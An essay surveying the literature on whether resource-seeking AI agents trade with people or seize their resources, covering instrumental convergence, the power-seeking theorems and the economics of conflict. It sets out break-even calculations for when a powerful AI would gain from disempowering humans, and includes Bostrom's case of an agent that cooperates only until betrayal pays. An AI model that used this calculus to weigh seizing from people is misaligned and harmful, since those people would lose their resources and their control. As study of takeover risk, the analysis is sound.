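# When Resource-Seeking Agents Trade Instead of Seizing

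## The question and the terms it uses

Suppose an artificial agent needs zinc, and people already own all the zinc within its reach. It can exchange money, work or computing time for the metal, or it can take it. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) builds an economic model on this case, with an AI that makes paperclips and gives no weight to human welfare. A state that wants a neighbour's oilfield or a herder who wants a neighbour's cattle faces the same choice. Economists and political scientists studied this choice long before anyone applied it to machines.

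A resource-seeking agent wants more resources because they help with almost any goal it might have. Trade means getting resources through an exchange that both sides prefer to no exchange. Seizure means getting them without the holder's consent, by force, by theft or by disempowering the holder. Trade can leave both sides better off because each gives up something it values less than what it gets. The extra value, summed over both sides, is called the gains from trade. Seizure moves resources from one holder to another and often destroys some of them, so an agent that seizes accepts a smaller total in the hope of getting a larger share.

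### Why almost any goal calls for resources

Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". One of them is a drive to acquire resources. In a conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he listed the basic resources as space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work), and said that AI systems will seek them because having more helps with almost every goal.

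The standard example of resource-seeking is the chess robot in *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013). The robot's only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. More computing power improves its search for moves, and money buys chess books and tutors, so it benefits from both even though nobody designed it to seek either. Its goal also doesn't penalize breaking into computers or robbing banks. The robot has reason to acquire resources early, because it can use them for longer and can keep others from getting them.

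Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalised the point as instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals share many intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources. He argued that even an agent that cares only about one small volume of space could use outside matter to defend that volume or to build computers that work out how best to arrange it.

None of this settles how an agent will get what others already own. Omohundro's 2013 essay describes resource-seeking systems going after other people's holdings "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder", but gives no rule for choosing among these methods. Bostrom left a similar question open. Gathering more resources may not be worthwhile for an agent among rivals of similar power, and Bostrom wrote that strategic considerations complicate its reasons for doing so "in ways that we do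 not currently fully comprehend".

More recently, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) disputes the inference that agents will pursue power because it is useful. It separates three claims that writers often conflate: that power would help with most goals, that many intelligent agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Each claim is harder to establish than the one before. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but that does not mean Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught, because Thorstad also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

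That objection depends on the agent having scruples, or at least several conflicting goals. An agent with neither can still choose between trade and seizure, and may trade when seizure would leave it worse off, just as a thief without a conscience buys bread when stealing it is too risky.

### The early disagreement

Two early writers held that cooperation is itself a convergent goal. The first, Hall, relied mainly on comparative advantage in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of the 2007 book *Beyond AI*. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it can make that good at a lower opportunity cost than another producer, even if it is slower at making everything. In Hall's example, a skilled worker can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, and a neighbour, Joe, can make one of either. In an eight-hour day, the skilled worker makes 64 widgets and Joe makes 8 doohickeys,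 and they trade 12 widgets for the 8 doohickeys. The skilled worker ends up with 52 widgets and 8 doohickeys, which would have taken eight and a half hours to make alone. Joe ends up with 12 widgets, which would have taken him twelve hours. Hall concludes that AIs will still gain from trading with people, however productive the AIs become.

The arithmetic is right, but it compares trade only with the absence of trade. If the skilled worker took Joe's doohickeys and gave nothing in return, the worker would end the day with 64 widgets and 8 doohickeys, which would take ten hours to make alone. Trade saves the skilled worker half an hour, while seizure would save two hours, minus any losses from effort, damage or missed business the next day. Comparative advantage therefore protects Joe only if those losses are worth more than an hour and a half of the worker's time.

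Some of Hall's other arguments bear on that cost. Hall argued that an AI with no fixed lifespan has a long future to lose and a long time in which a hidden crime may be discovered. Hall also cited a 2006 World Bank survey in which natural resources make up 2 percent of wealth in rich countries and 26 percent in poor ones. Roughly 80 percent of wealth in the rich countries is intangible, about half of it people's education and skills and half the value of institutions, which a conqueror cannot easily take. This argument applies to an agent that wants a working economy, but much less to one that wants a raw material such as zinc. Hall conceded that gaps in ability among AIs could be wider than those among humans and more closely tied to an early lead in gathering resources, which could remove the evolutionary pressure towards reciprocity.

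The second writer, Mark Waser, based his 2008 case on retaliation. Waser (2014), in *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self*, restates the argument, citing humans as the existence proof that any intelligence with adequate foresight will realise that disregard for others works only briefly, until the villagers start gathering "pitchforks and torches". Waser also records that Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman replied in 2010 by asking what happens if the AI is too powerful for humans to threaten. He answers that many diverse entities do better than a single immense one, so sociability eventually wins out whether or not anyone can threaten the AI. But he grants that a badly designed system could behave like a sociopath for long enough to be a problem, which concedes most of Fox and Shulman's objection.

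Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, later answered both Hall and Waser with a formal model in which agents trade only while trade brings in more than force would. Omohundro did not regard conflict as inevitable. The abstract of his 2009 talk, *Creating a Cooperative Future*, describes rivals who make themselves ever more complex so that opponents must waste resources on sensing and modelling them. This uses up resources on all sides and gives each a reason to prefer peaceful coexistence. Some weaker entities might even hold out against stronger ones, because setting a hard problem can be much easier than solving it. That last step assumes that P does not equal NP, an unproved conjecture in computer science.

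### Three outcomes and the break-even probability

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, treats the question as one of degree. In this account, an AI's decision depends on how much utility it expects from cooperation, successful aggression and failed aggression. Utility is the value an agent places on an outcome. The usual assumption is that the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

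A little algebra turns this comparison into a threshold. Let T be the resources that the agent holds after trade, S what it holds after a successful seizure, and F what it holds after a failed one, all net of fighting costs. Write u(x) for the utility of holding x, and p for the probability that a seizure succeeds. Trade gives u(T). An attempt at seizure gives, on average,

p × u(S) + (1 − p) × u(F).

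Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the break-even probability, the chance of successful seizure at which the agent is indifferent between seizing and trading:

p* = (u(T) − u(F)) / (u(S) − u(F)).

The agent seizes if p is above p* and trades if p is below p*. The formula applies when a successful seizure is better for the agent than trade, and trade is better than a failed seizure. If trade is at least as good as a successful seizure, the agent trades whatever the value of p.

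Suppose T = 40, S = 100 and F = 0. If utility is linear, so that each unit of resources is worth as much as the last, p* is 40/100, or 0.40, and the agent attacks at slightly worse than even odds. If utility is the square root of resources, so that each further unit adds less, the utility of trade is √40, about 6.32, and that of victory is √100, or 10, so p* rises to about 0.63. This agent needs much better odds because it gains more utility in going from 0 to 40 than from 40 to 100. If utility is the square of resources, as it might roughly be for a project that is worth little until nearly complete, p* drops to 0.16, and the agent accepts a much greater risk of defeat.

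Changing one outcome at a time moves the threshold as follows.

| Case | p*, linear utility | p*, square-root utility |
|---|---|---|
| T = 40, S = 100, F = 0 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Better terms of trade: T = 60 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Costlier victory: S = 80 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Milder defeat: F = 20 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

Shulman's main point is that an AI that might beat humanity, but cannot be confident of it, is both less likely to win a fight and less motivated to start one. In the linear example, attempting seizure beats trade by an average of 59 units when p is 0.99 and by 10 when p is 0.5, but is worse than trade by 10 when p is 0.3. Arguments about very powerful AIs, for which p is close to 1, therefore overstate the danger from weaker ones if applied to them unchanged. The same reasoning supports Fox and Shulman's reply to Waser, because as p approaches 1 the risk of failure disappears and the AI's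 choice depends only on how T compares with S.

Shulman drew two practical suggestions from this for the case where reliably safe AI proves infeasible. The first is to build systems whose demands take few resources to satisfy. If the linear agent has no use for anything beyond 50 units, victory is worth 50 to it and p* rises from 0.40 to 0.80. If it has no use for anything beyond 40, trade already gives it all it wants and it has no reason to fight. Bostrom gives an example that counts against relying on this, in which an agent built to make exactly 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources without limit to keep checking that it had made 32. But the example assumes that acquiring resources has no relevant downside for the agent. Each further check gains the agent very little, so it would not be worth a fight with any real risk of loss. The worry returns mainly where seizure has almost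 no downside and is nearly certain to succeed.

Shulman also suggests that people credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what the AI gets from cooperation and what it would get from successful aggression. In the table, this corresponds to raising T. The AI has to believe the commitment, since a promise of 60 that it expects people to break is worth less to it than 60.

The threshold also explains Bostrom's warning that an agent that wants only to calculate digits of pi may cooperate while cooperation yields more digits, then turn on its partners once destroying them would yield more. A long record of honest trade is therefore evidence that p has so far stayed below p*, but weaker evidence about what the agent would do if its odds improved.

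### When the other side also chooses

The formula treats p, T, S and F as given, but the owner of the zinc can change them by arming, hiding the metal, offering a better price or striking first. What the owner does depends on what they expect from the agent. Game theory is the study of decisions that depend on each other in this way, and three of its ideas recur throughout the subject.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Such an outcome can persist among self-interested players even if it isn't good for any of them.

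The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known case of a bad equilibrium. Suppose two neighbours each decide whether to deal honestly or to grab. If both deal honestly, each gets 3, and if both grab, each gets 1. If only one grabs, the grabber gets 5 and the victim gets 0. Each does better by grabbing, whatever the other does, so mutual grabbing, known more generally as mutual defection, is the only Nash equilibrium, although both would prefer mutual honesty. The EA Foundation, a charity, treats many failures of cooperation between powerful actors as mutual defection, and warns that the losses from failed bargaining may grow massively with the actors' capabilities.

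The discount factor is the weight, between 0 and 1, that an agent gives to the next period's payoff relative to this period's. At 0.9, an income of 40 next year counts as 36 today, and trade that brings in 40 every year forever, starting now, is worth 400. At 0.5, the same trade is worth only 80. If seizure brought in 100 once and ended all later trade, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would do better to keep trading, even if it were certain to win, while an agent at 0.5 would do better to seize. Thompson applies this kind of reasoning to repeated exchange between humans and a far stronger AI.

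Six quantities, then, do most of the work in deciding between trade and seizure:

- the cost of fighting, which lowers both S and F and so raises the odds that an attacker needs;
- the reliability of deals, since T is worth its full amount only if the other side keeps its word;
- the length of the relationship, which determines how many future exchanges count towards T;
- the gap in power, which raises p and may also make victory cheaper;
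- the value of the other side as a going concern, because a ruined producer has nothing more to sell;
- enforcement by courts, police or other owners, which makes seizure less likely to succeed and failure more painful.

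## What the power-seeking theorems imply about other agents

Several researchers have tried to prove Omohundro and Bostrom's informal argument that agents with almost any goal gain from having more resources or power. Their proofs are relevant to the choice between trade and seizure only because of the assumptions they make about the people or machines that already hold the resources.

### Regions, resources and cheap lunches

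The universe in Benson-Tilsen and Soares' model consists of n regions. Each region i has a state sᵢ. A mine, for example, might be full, half dug or flooded. At every time step an agent picks one action for each region, and the region's next state depends only on that action and its current state. The agent also holds a pool of resources, which can include energy, matter or a technology. It assigns part of the pool, Rᵢ, to each region i, and Rᵢ determines which actions it can take there. Each action returns a set of resources, which may be larger or smaller than Rᵢ. The pool at the next step is whatever the agent left unassigned plus whatever the actions returned.

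The agent's utility is a sum over regions, U = U₁(s₁) + … + Uₙ(sₙ), evaluated at the final step. The agent follows a feasible plan that maximizes U. Nothing in the model is random, so the agent knows how every plan will end.

The theorems rest on four definitions:

- A null action in region i returns nothing beyond the resources assigned to it. A non-null action returns something new.
- The agent is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ is the same for every state of the region.
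- A cheap lunch is a plan for one region in which every action gives back at least what it used, and at least one action is non-null. Solar panels are the authors' example of something that pays for itself in this way.
- A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to begin with.

A cheap lunch is compatible with a plan for the other regions if it uses only resources that the plan leaves idle there.

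**Theorem 1.** Suppose the agent is indifferent to region i, and a cheap lunch in i is compatible with some optimal plan. Then at least one optimal plan includes a non-null action in i. Harvesting the region doesn't harm the agent's goals, so the agent may do it but doesn't have to.

**Theorem 2.** Let u be the highest utility the agent can get in the other regions without resources from region i. Suppose a compatible cheap lunch in i supplies what the agent needs for a plan b in the other regions, and U(b) > u. If the agent is indifferent to i, every optimal plan includes a non-null action in i.

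**Theorem 3** extends Theorem 2 to an agent that cares about region i. The region's state can change the agent's utility by at most Δuᵢ = max |Uᵢ(s) − Uᵢ(s′)|. The conclusion of Theorem 2 still holds if U(b) > u + Δuᵢ, because the agent then gains more elsewhere than it loses in the region, even if harvesting turns the region's best possible state into its worst.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their theorems are not mathematically difficult. The theorems are useful because of their conditions, since anyone who expects an agent to leave a region alone has to dispute those conditions.

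### The Bit Universe with six bits

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world, the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns the bit into X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or back. Its utility is a weighted count of the 1s, with a weight for each region.

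In a toy example, there are two regions of three bits each. People live in region h, which starts as 101, and region g starts as 000. The agent has no energy and gives g a weight of 1. If it leaves h alone, it can at best burn one bit of g to flip another, for a utility of 1. If it is indifferent to h, it burns all three bits there and uses the energy to turn g into 111, for a utility of 3. Since burning is a free lunch and 3 is more than 1, Theorem 2 implies that every optimal plan harvests h.

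Giving h a positive weight changes what the agent does there, as this table shows.

| Weight on h | Final state of h | Final state of g | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | XXX | 111 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 1X1 | two 1s, one X | 3.5 |
| 2 | 111 | one 1, two Xs | 7 |

At 0.25 the agent still burns everything in h. At 0.75 it spares the 1s and burns the 0. At 2 it burns bits of g to fill h with 1s. If the people in h like the pattern 101, they lose it in all three cases. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that real agents likewise consume regions they don't care about and rearrange those they do care about to suit their own values.

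But the inhabitants of region h can't act, so they can't hide, guard or sell their bits, and the agent's only moves are burning and flipping. The example therefore shows what happens to owners who can neither resist nor offer anything, which is the case where the alternatives to seizure are weakest.

### Abundance, and owners who can respond

Some critics of Omohundro, including the physicist Frank Tipler, expected powerful machines to leave people alone because resources are so plentiful elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that an agent has no reason to skip the Earth for a richer asteroid belt, since it can harvest both. The critics would have to show that stripping the Earth would use more resources than it yields. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find this implausible, because each square metre of land receives roughly 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds on average about 10⁸ joules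 of chemical energy in living matter.

The answer is sound for an agent with idle equipment. An agent whose machines are all busy in the asteroid belt has to move some of them to Earth, and loses whatever they would have produced. Seizing Earth's resources also requires overcoming any resistance, which the energy figures don't include. And an agent that wants Earth's resources as well as the asteroids' could still trade for them.

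Benson-Tilsen and Soares hold that Waser's optimism about trade is reasonable as long as the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. They expect that a machine with a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for enough superiority to overcome all opposition, would instead take whatever action yields the most, with little regard for whether people could still live in the region afterwards. None of the three theorems compares buying resources with seizing them, so this conclusion rests on the assumption that the agent maximises utility and on a judgement about how much it would gain by force.

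The model also has an acknowledged limit that matters more here than in the original argument. It handles other agents only if the first agent can predict the results of its own actions in a region, inhabited or not. The model can therefore represent a mine owner who reinforces the gate after a first raid, because the raid changes the state of the region, but not one who reinforces it because they expect a raid, since the rule for how the region changes doesn't depend on the agent's plans.

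### POWER and keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from a different definition. They work with Markov decision processes, a standard model in machine learning in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each one. A reward function lists how much each state is worth. The discount factor is γ. Writing V*(s) for the most discounted reward that the agent can collect starting from state s, they define

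POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward for the current state and the average runs over many possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for where the agent already is, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. POWER therefore measures how well an agent could do from a given position if its goal were drawn at random.

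Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a single state, such as being switched off, has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. With n states to choose from, its POWER is n/(n + 1).

Turner and colleagues define "most" reward functions by taking any reward function, reassigning its rewards among the states in every possible way, and counting how many of the reassignments make each action optimal. If the options after one action include a relabelled copy of the options after another, the first action is optimal under at least as many reassignments as the second, and under more if it also leads to additional options that could be optimal. In Pac-Man, moving into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state,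 while other moves leave thousands of possibilities open. An agent that maximises average reward over the long run therefore avoids the ghost under most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

More options are better in this sense, but we can infer little from that about how much risk an agent would take to gain them. Suppose an agent ranks positions by POWER. Trade leaves it with nine options, a successful seizure would give it ten, and a failed one would get it switched off. These positions have POWER of 0.9, about 0.909 and 0.5, so seizure is better only if its chance of success exceeds about 0.98. If trade left the same agent with only two options, the threshold would be about 0.41.

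Keeping options open can also be a reason for restraint. Turner and colleagues note that a robot crossing a room tends to avoid breaking a vase, because breakage is irreversible. Similarly, an agent that buys from a mine owner this year can often still attack next year, while an agent that has killed the owner can't go back to buying from them. Restraint loses this advantage if the owner is using the time to arm.

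Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents will tend to gather resources at other agents' expense. They call this an extrapolation and write that they do not yet formally understand "if, when, or why" POWER-seeking disempowers others. Turner later argued in *lower stakes alignment scenario* that the danger depends on the structure of the environment. Its thought experiment places an AI in one half of a universe, where no humans live, so seeking power over people is not a convergent goal.

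### Two agents in one game

Jacob Stavrianos extended POWER to games in a research project that Turner mentored. A player's POWER in a game is the best reward it could get if everyone else kept to their current strategies, averaged over the goals it might have. The main theorem concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total, c. The players' POWERs then add up to at least c, and to exactly c only in a Nash equilibrium.

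A coin game shows why. Two players each show a coin. The first wins a stake of 1 if the coins match, and the second wins it if they differ. If both always show heads, the first player has a POWER of 1. So does the second, who could win every time by switching to tails. The sum is 2, although there is only 1 to win. If both choose at random, neither can do better than 1/2 on average, and the sum falls to 1. Once players stop making mistakes that others could exploit, one can gain POWER only if another loses it, which Stavrianos calls power-scarcity.

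The theorem assumes conflict, since a player in a constant-sum game can gain only if another loses. Trade doesn't fit that assumption. If zinc is worth 2 to its owner and 6 to the agent, a sale at a price of 4 leaves each of them better off by 2. Theft may not fit it either. *zero sum is a misnomer* points out that payoffs in game theory are utilities, and that moving a fixed stock of resources around can change total utility a great deal. A follow-up to Stavrianos's project, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, treats constant-sum games as one extreme and games in which everyone gets the same payoff as the other. It hypothesises that POWER becomes scarcer as the players' goals diverge. Most dealings between a buyer and an owner lie between the two extremes, so the constant-sum proof doesn't cover them.

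*Instrumental convergence* (Harris and Suo, 2022) tested this middle ground by simulating two agents in a 31-cell maze. Agent H, representing a human, first learned the best behaviour for each of many randomly drawn goals, with no other agent present. Harris and Suo then froze H's behaviour and trained agent A, representing a much faster-learning AI, to do as well as possible against it. The two agents' goals were statistically independent. The researchers computed both agents' POWER for every pair of positions and measured the correlation between them. A positive correlation would mean that situations that are good for one agent tend to be good for the other, and a negative correlation would mean that they tend to be bad for the other.

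| | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative. In an earlier part of the series, Harris describes such agents as "emergently competitive", because they clash over intermediate positions without having opposed goals. Barring the agents from sharing a cell reduced the clash between short-sighted agents, since both did better by keeping their distance, but increased it between far-sighted ones. Agent A's POWER was highest where it could trap H in a dead-end corridor, and this advantage appeared fairly abruptly once γ rose somewhat above 0.9. So a longer view made blocking the other agent more attractive, although a longer view also makes future trade valuable.

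That second effect could not occur in this set-up. The agents had nothing to exchange and no way to make an offer, and H never adapted to A. The rewards also depended on both agents' positions together, so each agent cared where the other stood. This is how A could lower H's POWER even when they could pass through each other. A buyer of zinc normally doesn't care where the seller stands, which removes this source of conflict. The experiments are good evidence that independent goals can produce rivalry over positions, but they don't test whether the rivals would rather pay each other.

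### Choosing more power over less

The most general results are in Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Tarsney drops the regions and the step-by-step rewards, and treats an agent's future as a tree of choices and chance events. Each strategy gives a probability distribution over final outcomes, which Tarsney calls a lottery. An agent has more power if it can choose from a larger set of lotteries. Its goals are random, meaning that no outcome is favoured in advance, no pattern of preferences is ruled out, and the agent cares about something.

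Two of the results concern options that strictly add to what the agent could already do. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If it extends the range in every direction, as extra money or energy might, the agent is practically certain to choose it and would accept some small risk of a bad outcome to reach it. The size of that risk depends on the agent's utilities, which the theorem does not specify.

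An agent making a real choice usually gains some possibilities and loses others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what random agents will do in all such cases. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/4, with 1/12 for each of the rest. An agent that is happy with nine of the ten outcomes gets an expected utility of 1 from the first option and 11/12 from the second. An agent that wants just one outcome gets 1/9 from the first and 1/4 from the second. Trade and seizure can differ in the same way. A secure contract might protect against the worst outcomes while a conquest raises the chance of the best, and we would then need to know the agent's goals to say which it prefers.

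Near-absolute power is an exception, because an agent that could bring about almost any outcome would face few trade-offs. Tarsney expects most agents to be tempted by it unless they already have very good prospects without it or seeking it would require large sacrifices. Tarsney thinks the theorems may be relatively uninformative about situations with many agents of comparable strength.

Tarsney also says that the results do not connect seeking power with disempowering others. In one example, friends ordering a pizza are so deferential that any of them could get whatever toppings they asked for, so all of them have absolute power over the order at once. Power becomes at least partly rivalrous when people want different things and won't give way. A shop that sells to anyone falls between these cases, because one customer's ability to buy flour usually takes little away from the next customer's.

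### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, disputes the step from these theorems to real machines. One objection is that the Bit Universe takes the weights on its regions as given. Designers could give the human region a large weight, and resources would then flow towards people. This happens in the last row of the six-bit table, although the people there still don't get to choose the pattern. Thorstad also suggests giving agents bounded utility or an aversion to risk, either of which can raise the break-even probability, as the square root did in the earlier example.

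Another objection is to counting options. Suppose a designer replaces the single "switched off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. By the voting method, most reward functions now favour entering Dreamland. If that prediction is right, the danger has an easy fix. But if it is wrong because a clever agent would see that the states are all much alike, counting states was never a good guide to what agents do.

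In the 2026 paper, Thorstad adds that reassigning rewards tells us little about any particular agent. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could instead have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her. Most reassignments of their values would favour one of these crimes, but that doesn't make any of them likely. This is a strong reply to anyone who reads the theorems as forecasts about agents trained with some care. Turner has since moved in a similar direction, and a note above Stavrianos's article on Turner's site calls it a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying a trained system's goals.

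Tarsney replies to the worry about scruples that, if we know nothing about an agent's values, the agent is no more likely to be averse to power than to want it. That is reasonable given the assumption, but Thorstad argues that designers know something about those values. The dispute settles less about whether an agent will trade or seize than it seems to, because even an agent with random goals and no morals has to compare the two.

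### From useful resources to seizure

An example within Benson-Tilsen and Soares' model shows why their theorems can't be used to compare trading with seizing. Suppose an agent is indifferent to a mining region but needs zinc for a project elsewhere, and has some idle machines. It can lend the machines to the mine's owners for one time step and get them back with 5 units of zinc as rent. It can instead use them to raid the mine and get them back with 8 units. Both plans are cheap lunches, but the agent will raid if more zinc gives it more utility.

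Now suppose that the owners would flood part of the mine during a raid, so that a raid brings in only 3 units. The agent rents out its machines for zinc instead. Theorem 2's conclusion holds in both cases, because renting out machines for zinc and stealing the zinc are both non-null actions. The theorem establishes that the agent will get something from the region, but the method depends on how much each action returns, and the modeller has to supply those amounts.

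A cheap lunch must give back everything it used, which rules out both a raid that destroys the machines and an ordinary purchase, where the money is gone for good. The agent may still choose either, but the theorems no longer guarantee that it will harvest the region at all. Because nothing in the model is random, the agent knows in advance whether a raid will work, so it never has to weigh the outcome F of a failed seizure.

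In the notation of the break-even formula, the theorems support the claim that utility u(x) rises with resources x, so an agent would rather hold S than T if S is larger. The agent will seize only if p is also above the break-even probability. Whether it is depends on how well the other side can defend itself, what it would destroy rather than surrender, what it offers in exchange, and whether it would keep offering it. Even an agent with a decisive strategic advantage gains from seizing only if S exceeds T after subtracting the resources lost to fighting, which depend on how much each side decides to spend on arms.

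## How costly fighting becomes when no one enforces property

According to *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006), Haavelmo was the first economist to model the choice between producing goods and grabbing them, in 1954. The idea had little influence until Jack Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman took it up decades later. In these models, no court or police force protects property. Each agent divides its resources between production and arms, which it uses to take things or to keep them. How much each side spends on arms depends on how much it expects the other to spend.

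### From arms to the odds of winning

A contest success function is a formula that turns each side's spending on arms into its chance of winning, or its share of the prize. The most common one is the ratio form,

p₁ = g₁ᵐ / (g₁ᵐ + g₂ᵐ),

where g₁ and g₂ are the two sides' arms and m is decisiveness, which measures how strongly an advantage in arms raises the chance of winning. Sides with equal arms have equal chances whatever the value of m. If side 1 has twice as many arms as side 2, it wins with a probability of 56 percent when m is 1/3, 67 percent when m is 1 and 89 percent when m is 3. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, points out that as m grows without limit the larger force becomes certain to win, which is what the standard Lanchester equations of military combat assume.

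The value of m also reflects how much luck matters. Suppose each side's performance in battle equals its arms multiplied by a random number, and the better performance wins. With a suitable distribution for the random numbers, this gives exactly the ratio form, and a higher m means that luck matters less. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of these functions, so the values of m used here are only illustrations.

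### What two equal rivals spend

Suppose two agents have R units of resources each. Each spends g on arms and puts the rest into production. Their output goes into a common pool, and the contest decides who gets it. Side 1 therefore expects

V₁ = p₁ × (2R − g₁ − g₂).

An extra unit of arms raises side 1's chance of winning by m g₁ᵐ⁻¹ g₂ᵐ / (g₁ᵐ + g₂ᵐ)², which comes to m/(4g) when both sides have g. The pool is then worth 2(R − g), so the extra unit gains side 1 an average of m/(4g) × 2(R − g). It also shrinks the pool by one unit, and side 1 would have expected to get half of that. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss:

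m/(4g) × 2(R − g) = 1/2.

Multiplying both sides by 2g gives m(R − g) = g, and therefore

g = mR / (1 + m).

Each side ends up with R/(1 + m) on average. For R = 100 the results are as follows.

| Decisiveness m | Arms per side | Output each side expects |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 25 | 75 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 75 | 25 |

Without arms each side would have 100, but the two can't get there by cutting back on their own. They face the prisoner's dilemma again, except that each side chooses how much to grab, not just whether to. With m = 1, if both spent only 10 on arms, each would expect 90. But a side that then raised its spending to 35 would expect about 121 and leave the other with 34. When both spend 50, neither gains by changing its spending.

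Real conflicts usually cost less than those in the model. *Trade, Insecurity, and the Costs of Conflict* (Garfinkel, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2022) cites an estimate by Blomberg and Hess that conflict lowered consumption by 9 percent in the average country between 1954 and 2005, and by more than half in Iraq and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The estimate leaves out military spending, which averaged 2.4 percent of world output in 2020. One likely reason real conflicts cost less is that the two sides in the model fight over everything they produce, while most states dispute only a small part of what they own.

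Arming costs alone don't give an agent a reason to prefer trade. If it needs the same arms whether it trades, wins or loses, then T, S and F all fall by the same amount, and with linear utility the break-even probability doesn't change. The costs affect the choice only if an outcome removes the need for arms. A reliable peace would do that, saving each side 25, 50 or 75 units in the three cases above. Eliminating the rival would also do it, which is one reason agents that could settle may still fight.

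A peace that rests on the threat of war saves much less. Suppose m is 1 and open war would destroy half the pool. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that if the sides avoid war by dividing the pool according to their chances of winning, they still spend 50 each on arms, because an extra unit of arms improves their bargaining position as much as it would improve their odds in battle. Each gets 50 instead of the 25 it could expect from war. If they instead split equally what they save by not fighting, arms have less effect on the division, so spending falls to 33 each and each side gets 67, still well short of 100. Garfinkel and Skaperdas conclude that norms against making threats can be valuable even where nobody enforces them, because they make the terms of a deal depend less on arms.

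### When one side is poorer or more productive

Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argues that poorer contenders often improve their position against richer ones, because they have reason to put relatively more into fighting. The richer side gains ground only when fighting is decisive enough. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith return to this claim in a chapter of the same title in a handbook of experimental results.

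Suppose one side starts with 140 units and the other with 60, and they contest their pooled output as before. The table shows the equilibrium, rounded to whole units, for four values of m.

| m | Arms, richer side | Arms, poorer side | Richer side expects | Poorer side expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 25 | 25 | 75 | 75 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 73 | 60 | 43 | 24 |
| 5 | 76 | 60 | 49 | 15 |

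At m = 1/3 the poorer side expects 75 units, more than the 60 it started with and would keep if property were secure. At m = 1 it loses 10 units, but its share of the total rises from 30 percent to 50. At m = 3 it spends everything it has on arms and still can't match its rival, but its share is 36 percent. Its share falls below the original 30 percent only in the last row.

Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, finds that, other things being equal, an agent has less power the more its resources would be worth in a competitive market. Suppose two agents have 100 units each and m is 1, but a unit of side 1's resources produces twice as much output. Side 1 gives up more output for each unit of arms, so it puts 44 units into arms while side 2 puts in 62, which gives side 2 a 59 percent chance of winning. Secure property would raise side 1's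 expected output from about 62 units to 200 and side 2's from 88 to 100, so the more productive agent has far more to gain from enforcement.

This works against Joe's skilled neighbour in Hall's example, but it would not hold back every capable machine. An agent that is twice as good at making both arms and goods is in the same position as one with twice the resources. At m = 1 it would therefore match a rival with 100 units, and each would expect an equal share. Garfinkel and Skaperdas add that the exact tie between rich and poor assumes that neither side minds risk and that neither side's input makes the other's more productive. If either assumption fails, the side with more resources tends to have better odds.

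### When anarchy lasts, and when it needs no arms

In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) defines anarchy as a situation in which no higher authority controls how people take resources or protect their own. Anarchy can be orderly, but it lasts only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns (m is low enough) and incomes stay above the minimum that participants need to survive. Otherwise it may turn into a formless state that Hirshleifer calls "amorphy", or into a more organised system such as a hierarchy.

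If two equal rivals have 100 units each and each needs 40 to survive, the second condition holds only when m is 1.5 or less, because R/(1 + m) must be at least 40. If weapons are more decisive than that, arming would leave both rivals below the minimum even if neither ever won a battle. An AI system that can run on very little has a lower minimum than a human community and could hold out longer in such a contest.

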